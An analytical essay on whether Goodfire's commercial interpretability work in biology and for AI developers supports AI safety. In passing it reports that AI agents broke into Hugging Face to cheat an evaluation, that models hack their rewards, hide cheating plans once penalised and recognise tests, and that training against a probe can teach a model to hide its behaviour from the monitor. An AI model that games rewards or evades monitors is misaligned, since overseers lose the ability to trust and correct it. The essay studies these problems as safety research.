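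The methods are public too. Balsam says Goodfire has published nearly all of its research, and the company has released some of its autoencoders for anyone to use. Academic groups such as Simon and Zou's have built free tools for protein models. Two outsiders were able to attempt a reproduction of the tree of life in Evo 2 within five days, but their result was weaker. This could mean either that the original finding is fragile or that skill still matters and is worth paying for.

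Free or cheap predictions may be an even bigger problem, because many customers only want the answer. In September 2026 Google DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains precomputed predictions for nine billion single-letter changes to human DNA, while EVEE covers 4.2 million variants. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist, expects the atlas to save his laboratory the computing, since his team can look variants up (Randolph and Hall, *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*).

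The atlas is only a partial substitute. Google DeepMind presents it as a starting point for research, and it is far less accurate than AlphaFold's protein structures. It covers only single-letter changes, so it could not have scored the four-letter MEPE deletion that EVEE reportedly helped to reclassify. It is free for academics, but Randolph and Hall report that drugmakers and other commercial users must buy a licence, after AlphaFold's free database had reportedly caused tension inside Google. The atlas gives academic geneticists one less reason to pay anyone. Goodfire would have to compete for drug companies' business with a seller that has far more money, though the licence suggests that Google thinks such customers will pay.

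Large organisations can also do the work themselves. Microsoft produced the study that traced cell-type predictions back to individual genes. Recursion has hired Hoifung Poon, who spent more than 15 years at Microsoft Research, as its chief AI officer. The customers with the most money therefore need an outside supplier least, though having an in-house team doesn't rule out hiring help, and Goodfire lists Microsoft as a partner.

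Automation may also push down the price of the seller's own labour. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, used an estimate that AI costs about 3% as much as human work to compare Silico with a researcher paid $30,000 a month. If ten Silico seats, costing $120,000 a year in total, could replace a $2 million project, Goodfire would need about 17 such customers to earn what it used to earn from one. Balsam doubts that this will happen soon, arguing that better tools need more skilled operators and that Goodfire has the best ones. That is plausible for difficult projects, but a customer with a fairly standard question, such as which known property drives a classifier, has less reason to pay for experts.

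### Where Goodfire's business has gone

Silico began as an internal tool at Goodfire. The company noticed that its own research had sped up and decided to sell the software, pitching it as AI that can debug other AI. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists Silico's applications as language models, life sciences, robotics and vision.

The early users named in the show notes to Balsam's interview all work on language models or the systems that run them. Baseten, which hosts AI models for other companies, is using Silico to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. Prime Intellect is automating the later stages of training, and the researcher Cameron Berg is studying whether models can detect changes to their own activations. Goodfire's own staff did work on biology in a one-day contest, where they built classifiers for dangerous uses of protein models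 and steered one model towards proteins that bind better. An AI podcast would naturally pick examples for an audience of AI engineers, so these examples are better evidence of where the early interest is than of how the revenue divides.

The largest offer for Goodfire's skills also came from an AI developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times and that OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Chris Olah credited Cammarata with the idea of microscope AI, but trouble with OpenAI's own systems prompted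 the talks.

OpenAI has not gone on to buy Goodfire. Instead, in mid-November, it named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will assess its models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Independence has a clear commercial advantage for Goodfire, which would find it hard to sell to OpenAI's competitors if OpenAI owned it. Anthropic, one of the largest of those competitors, already owns a stake in Goodfire.

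A price above $5 billion is at least four times the valuation investors had paid a few months earlier, and revenue from scientific discovery can't easily explain it. If a buyer pays ten times yearly revenue, a $5 billion valuation requires $500 million a year, or 250 scientific projects at $2 million each. OpenAI may have had motives that don't depend on hospitals or drug companies. Acquirers often pay for talent and technology instead of current sales, and OpenAI may have wanted to stop a rival from getting Goodfire first.

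### The share science could carry

Revenue from scientific discoveries doesn't have to cover the full cost of interpretability research. Goodfire staff told the podcast Latent Space that the same tools work on language models, genomics and medical imaging. If AI developers pay to build the tools, a scientific project has to cover only its own staff and computing, so it becomes profitable at a much lower price. On the evidence so far, this is the most realistic form of the business, with science as a smaller line.

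A reasonable guess is that scientific customers could cover between a tenth and a third of a budget like the hypothetical one over the next few years, which would take roughly three to eight projects a year. The lower end is close to the number of partners Goodfire has announced, assuming they pay. The upper end probably requires at least one finding to hold up in a large independent test, which would give drug companies a reason to commit money upfront. One signing payment like Biomap's $10 million would bring in the same amount as five projects.

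The arrangement works only while the other customers stay. If AI developers stopped paying because they had built their own tools or bought the company, four projects a year with $1 million left over from each would support about eight researchers.

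## Does this market steer interpretability toward AI safety?

Even a small scientific business could matter for AI safety if it led researchers to build the methods needed for safety. Safety researchers hope to use interpretability to find out whether a powerful AI system is cheating, hiding something or pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, while hospitals hope to use it to find out what a model has learned about a disease. Goodfire's record suggests that the two kinds of work share staff and tools. But the methods have mostly moved from language models to biology, and the company's recent safety work was probably funded by investors and AI developers rather than hospitals.

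### How science could help

The simplest argument that it does is that discovery and safety work can share money and staff. Goodfire describes a single platform with two main uses, scientific discovery and the intentional design of AI models, so a customer for either one helps pay for software that serves both. Staff also move between the two. Liv Gorton was the first author of the company's February 2025 account of Evo 2. Six months later, Gorton and a colleague, Owen Lewis, published a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

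Dario Amodei made a broader commercial argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, the month Anthropic invested in Goodfire. He expected interpretability to be commercially useful, especially in industries that value an explanation for each decision. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from this, and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest in interpretability too. If he is right, the profit motive favours safety, because a tool that explains a decision to a customer can also help a developer learn why a model misbehaved. The argument applies better to decisions that someone has to justify, such as refusing a loan, than to biomarkers. Among Goodfire's science projects, it applies best to EVEE, which attaches an explanation to each score.

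Another argument is that researchers can use established science to find out when they have misread a model. Goodfire says that real applications give it empirical feedback. Biologists already know which parts of many proteins form helices, so Goodfire could check whether Evo 2's helix features were active in the right places. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the company has also recovered the periodic table from chemistry models trained on raw data. Researchers have no comparable set of known answers for checking claims about a language model's goals.

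However, customers don't pay for this check. A trial in new patients would test whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, but not whether Pleiades relied on fragment length. Goodfire could have misread the model and still found a good biomarker, if short fragments happen to be common in patients. It could also have read the model correctly and found a useless biomarker, if the model had learned a quirk in how a clinic stored its samples. A successful trial would help Goodfire's business whether or not the company had read the model correctly, but it would teach its researchers little about whether their tools work.

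Scientific discovery and safety work overlap most in the search for spurious signals. A diagnostic model that relies on which clinic drew the blood gives right answers for a wrong reason, and it will fail at the next hospital. A language model that passes a safety test because it recognises the test has a similar fault. In both cases the outputs look fine, so a researcher has to look for the cause inside the model or in its training data. Goodfire lists reducing such confounders among the aims of its work with Prima Mente, Arc and Mayo Clinic. A hospital that paid for this check on every new model would be funding practice in a skill that safety teams also use.

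### What a safety claim needs that a discovery does not

A company that wants to sell a biomarker needs to find one true feature. A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe needs confidence that nobody has missed a dangerous one, and this is much harder. Suppose that a model contains *n* features worth finding, and that a method detects each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. Then

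*P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

*P(all) = rⁿ*

With ten such features, the two chances are very different:

| Chance of detecting each feature | Finds at least one of ten | Finds all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 61% | Practically zero |
| 43% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The 9% and 43% rows use the shares of true features that Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered from artificial data. The 9% figure is the best result for the variant Goodfire used on Pleiades. Recovering either share could be enough for a seller of discoveries, but not for someone trying to rule out danger. The chance of finding a dangerous behaviour is probably even lower than these shares, because the autoencoders mostly recovered common features and a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

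An auditor who only wants to catch a bad model has an easier task. If ten features would each reveal that a model deceives its users, finding one is enough to raise the alarm. Much of today's safety work is of this kind, and a biomarker hunter's skills transfer to it fairly well, but they are poorly suited to supporting a claim that a model is safe on the grounds that nobody found a problem.

DNA models such as Evo 2 also lack the behaviours that make language models hard to audit: planning, deceiving and acting differently after recognising a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say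 so. A researcher who had only studied DNA models would have had no reason to look for this. The researchers also tested the method on a language model that had been deliberately made to misbehave, so they knew what an investigator ought to find. This weakens the claim that only science offers answers to check against.

Finally, a customer stops paying once a finding is good enough to use. Goodfire's write-up of the Alzheimer's project lacks an ablation and an untrained control, both of which a safety researcher would want. Prima Mente had less reason to insist on these tests, because if the 11 measurements hold up in new patients, it hardly matters how the model used them.

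Leap Laboratories moved from AI safety to selling the analysis of scientific data, which shows how far a market can pull a company from safety work. Its people have not left the field entirely, as Leap's Jessica Rumbelow co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) with researchers from Goodfire, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What Goodfire has published

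If scientific customers were steering Goodfire's research, science should take up a growing share of it. Goodfire lists 36 research publications between September 2024 and June 11, 2026, or 35 excluding one that summarises another.

The table sorts them by the subject in each title. "Science" covers searches for findings about nature and studies of models of biological or materials data. "Unwanted behaviour" covers attempts to detect, predict or correct problems in language models, such as hallucinations (statements the model makes up) or leaks of personal data. "General" covers everything else, mostly studies of how networks represent information.

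| Period | Science | Unwanted behaviour | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| January–June 2026 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 21 | 35 |

Science remained a small share of publications, with 2 of 16 in 2025 and 3 of 17 in the first half of 2026. Work on unwanted behaviour rose from 2 of 16 to 7 of 17. The seven include two studies of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, and a method for predicting rare failures from fewer trial runs. All of this work came before the security breaches at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so the breaches cannot explain the rise.

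A few titles could go in another column. The paper on adversarial examples is under "general" but is relevant to safety, and a project on personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, is more about privacy than dangerous AI. Moving either one would not change the trend. A larger limitation is that the table counts a short post the same as EVEE, which scored 4.2 million variants, so science may take up a larger share of Goodfire's staff time than of its titles (5 of 35).

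The company's interest in safety is also older than its published work on biology. In December 2024, two months before it published its account of Evo 2, Goodfire named auditing and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) among the most promising uses of its tools. It had already worked with another company, Haize Labs, on steering features to expose a model's vulnerabilities. Science customers therefore did not bring Goodfire to safety, and they do not seem to have drawn it away from safety either, unlike at Leap.

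### Which methods moved between language and biology?

Most of the methods in Goodfire's biology projects came from work on language models. Bussmann and colleagues developed the BatchTopK autoencoder for language models, and Goodfire later trained one on Pleiades. Steering worked on language models before Goodfire tried it on Evo 2, where it showed only early signs of success. Gujral and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to name protein features. Biology projects can contribute methods to AI safety, rather than money, only if some methods developed on biology models are then used on language models.

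Covariance pooling is the obvious candidate for a method that passed between general research and biology, since it helped EVEE score genetic variants. Goodfire published a general paper on it, *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, on April 10, 2026, and the EVEE paper four days later. Goodfire classed the first as fundamental research and the second as applied. Dooms is the first author of the pooling paper and the second author of the EVEE paper. The order of publication suggests that a general method moved into biology, but a four-day gap is weak evidence. The same people may have invented the method to solve a problem with DNA and then written it up in general terms.

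Where covariance pooling came from matters less than whether anyone has used it to make a language model safer. It could plausibly help, because a monitor that reads a long transcript has to condense the activations at thousands of positions into one score, just as EVEE's probe does for a stretch of DNA. Suppose one activation rises when a model is thinking about hidden tests and another rises when it edits a file. A covariance can distinguish a model that did both at the same moment from one that did them an hour apart, but a plain average can't. Goodfire does not appear to have publicly reported a monitor that uses covariance pooling, and the cheating signal it described in September 2026 came from a simpler method.

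Work on the shapes inside networks is better evidence that biology has influenced interpretability. Goodfire reported in August 2025 that Evo 2 arranges bacterial species along a curved surface, and in January 2026 that Pleiades represents fragment lengths along a curve. By May 2026 the company was publishing general papers such as *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* and *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (a manifold is a shape of this kind). An ordinary sparse autoencoder assumes that each concept is a single direction with a single strength. Goodfire's newer block-sparse featurizers give each concept a small group of numbers, so that a concept can have a shape. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a rabbit in a vision model then takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

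A biologist's tree helps researchers test such tools by giving them a known shape to look for. But a paper on how manifolds affect sparse autoencoders appeared on Goodfire's list only a week after the tree of life did, so the company's researchers must have been thinking about curved representations in general before the biology result came out. Biology probably encouraged this research, but it's hard to show that biology started it.

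### Who paid for the safety work?

Goodfire's public safety work in the autumn of 2026 consists mainly of four projects. None involves a hospital or a biology company.

The largest concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task, such as stealing the answer key to a test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal inside language models that accompanies this kind of behaviour. The researchers found it by taking the difference between two averages:

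*v = mean(x for cheating) − mean(x for honest work)*

Here *x* is the list of activations as a model processes a short, artificial example of code, and *v* is the direction that separates the two groups. Multiplying *v* by the activations at any later moment gives a score for how strongly the signal is present. To find out what the signal meant, the researchers looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most, much as biologists' collaborators name the features of a protein model. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image program that hid information it would need later. Neither is an example of code, so the signal seems to respond to the idea of gaming a measure.

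"Know" in the title therefore means that the activations contain a readable sign of cheating, which does not establish that the model understands its conduct as a person would. Probes for this signal caught cases that a second language model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning. Probes also need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations and a probe only multiplies and adds them. Having another model read everything takes far more computation at the scale involved. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts.

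Goodfire also reports that three leading open models hacked their rewards in 50–96% of attempts on three common tests of AI agents. These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. The examples include a model recognising that it is in an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying a memorised solution.

The paper has 18 authors, while the Alzheimer's write-up has seven from Goodfire. Goodfire names no customer for the paper, which used other companies' publicly released models. The money most likely came from Goodfire's investors.

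The second project used open models from Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute. Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. This training made Ai2's Olmo more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this willingness to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the problem while keeping the gains in capability.

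The method also found behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The example is silly, but the biology projects have not managed to find an unnamed pattern and confirm it. A person can read a cluster of odd stories and see what they share, while an unnamed feature of a DNA model may mean nothing to anyone. Feedback is faster too. Ai2 publishes its data, training recipes and intermediate versions, so Goodfire's researchers could change one component and measure the effect against the official model. The Alzheimer's biomarker has been awaiting a larger test since January. On this evidence, interpretability researchers can discover their mistakes sooner by working with open language models than by waiting for tests on patients.

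Ai2's materials are free, and its account of the project mentions no payment in either direction.

Baseten has a clearer commercial interest. In October 2026 it and Goodfire launched activation monitors, which are probes that run while a model works and flag signs of unwanted behaviour. Baseten's research group, Base Labs, writes in *Our research agenda* that many organisations hesitate to use open models because they do not trust them, and it plans a set of safety tools to change that. Baseten earns money by hosting open models, so it gains directly if monitors make customers less nervous. This is close to the market that Amodei predicted, although the buyers want assurance more than explanations.

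Rakuten had earlier come to Goodfire for something similar. In October 2025, Goodfire described using probes on autoencoder features to detect personal information in Rakuten's live systems. Goodfire staff presented this to Latent Space as an example of interpretability in production and also discussed the efficiency of such methods.

The fourth project is the assessment at OpenAI, which began with an agreement in November 2026. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's platform to examine models' internals. OpenAI says the purpose is to monitor, debug and align training runs, and that the main audience is its own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns during the work.

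The other assessors act more like inspectors. Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, but welcomes the extra help with interpretability. That seems fair. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust them.

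Safety researchers told NPR that the programme as a whole falls far short of the access OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Goodfire seems to have disclosed a fee for Goodfire's work. If anyone is paying Goodfire, it is presumably OpenAI, which had explored buying the company. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

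Scientific discoveries may still have helped fund safety work indirectly. Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement presented the Alzheimer's biomarkers alongside a method that halved a language model's hallucinations, and investors who liked the biomarkers also funded the hallucination work. But no customer for discoveries commissioned any of the four safety projects.

### Training a model against its own monitor

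Goodfire's most disputed safety work is its intentional design programme, which uses interpretability during training to control what a model learns.

Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes how Goodfire's researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations. They used the probe to steer the model while it ran, then trained the model further, rewarding it when the probe detected fewer hallucinations.

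A model can earn that reward by making up fewer facts, but it can also earn it if its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the made-up facts. The training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the second outcome needs no intention to deceive. OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to leave the plan out and went on cheating. Critics fear that training against a probe will likewise hide bad behaviour from the probe without stopping it.

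The damage could extend beyond one probe. Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a final test, just as Goodfire kept the OPTIMA patients out of the training data for its Alzheimer's classifier. If a developer trained a model to produce clean results on every tool available for reading its internals, those results would no longer mean much.

Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath accept much of this, and agreed on the podcast that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research. According to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of the interview, the company would not use these techniques against deception for now, and prefers problems it can measure, such as hallucinations. It also does not want to spoil other people's plans to use interpretability as a test. McGrath acknowledged that many researchers consider the approach hard and possibly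 doomed, and that some versions of it need a lot of extra computing.

The line between hallucination and deception is sensible. Anyone can check a made-up fact against a reliable source without looking inside the model, so the error rate would show if the probe stopped working. Skilful deception might not show up in such checks. But the restraint is voluntary, and Goodfire's customers include companies under pressure to fix their models quickly.

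The uses that Goodfire suggests for its reward-hacking probes are less risky because they don't reward a model for a low reading. A developer could pause a training run when the probes detect cheating, or find and repair tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Throwing out every attempt that the probes flag and training on the rest is a grey area, because the cheating that remained would be the kind the probes miss, and training would reinforce it.

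Medical models could be useful for studying whether training against a probe removes a problem or only hides it, and scientific customers would benefit from the work. Suppose a hospital's DNA model relies on which clinic drew the blood. A researcher could train the model against a probe that detects the clinic, then test it on patients from a new hospital. If its accuracy there improved, the model had probably stopped relying on the clinic. If the probe's reading fell but accuracy there did not improve, the model might just have moved the information where the probe couldn't find it. A DNA model is safe to experiment on, and the test on new patients does not depend on any interpretability tool. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, which would be a more direct contribution from science to safety than anything in the record so far.

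### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also settled for partial understanding, though it has no hospital customers to satisfy, so the market may not be to blame when other researchers do the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with Neel Nanda and six others in December 2025, describes the team's shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures its progress by empirical feedback.

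Goodfire's appeal to feedback from real applications sounds much the same. But DeepMind's team selects applications for their importance to safety, while Goodfire sells to hospitals and AI developers and has to consider what those customers will pay for. A pragmatic method for finding biomarkers may be good work, but the danger from AI isn't the reason for choosing it, as it is for a method that catches deceptive models.

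Commercial money has not ended ambitious research at Goodfire either. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are far easier to read than most of the field believes. Interpretability researchers had long thought that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is why they use sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata attributes the apparent disorder mostly to flaws in an early image model and to weak tools. One famous neuron responded to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, biologists could also study a DNA model's neurons directly and avoid much of the trouble with autoencoders.

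*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes praise for the post from some researchers and three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

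The measurements in Cammarata's companion paper show why even a good result may fall short for safety. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that a language model's neurons are sparse, and that people can describe them concisely and predict when they will be active. Part of their evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That is impressive if the goal is to understand what a model usually does. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. An average over ordinary text gives little information about such behaviour. If a model behaved dangerously in one conversation in a million, removing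 everything responsible for it would hardly change the average error.

The difference between finding one feature and finding all of them therefore matters here too. Goodfire has customers for partial explanations in biology, privacy and the debugging of training runs. No one has yet shown that any method is complete enough to certify a model as safe, so companies have no such method to sell.

### Has the microscope replaced anything?

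Olah's microscope AI would have made the world safer by a different route, because people would have used insights extracted from models instead of deploying agents. Better methods for auditing models would have been an additional benefit.

Goodfire's science projects do not work this way, because each gives the customer an insight together with the model, and a better understanding of the model is a reason to use it more. Prima Mente still uses Pleiades to score blood samples and is building a successor. EVEE needs Evo 2 to process each variant and a language model to write each explanation, so the doctor relies on two models for each finding. The Evo 2 features help people trust and improve Evo 2.

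The fragment-length classifier comes closest to replacing a model. A laboratory can run it without Pleiades, and it is cheaper and much easier to inspect. But the model it would replace scores blood samples, which is not the danger Olah had in mind. There would be a safety benefit only if someone gave up an agent, for instance if a drug company decided not to let AI systems run its experiments because it could learn enough from a model's internals. Prima Mente is not currently making that choice, since it is working on research agents as well as biomarkers.

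AI agents now do some of the interpretability work themselves. Goodfire's Silico platform relies on one to run its experiments, and Tigges and colleagues use agents to write descriptions of neurons. Cammarata, whom Olah credited with the idea of microscope AI, now recommends studying networks through experiments "at agentic scale". This may be the only practical way to examine a model with trillions of parameters, but it makes people increasingly dependent on one AI system to describe the inside of another. A biologist can test an agent's suggestion on new blood samples without knowing whether its account of the model is honest and complete, but a safety researcher has to ask.
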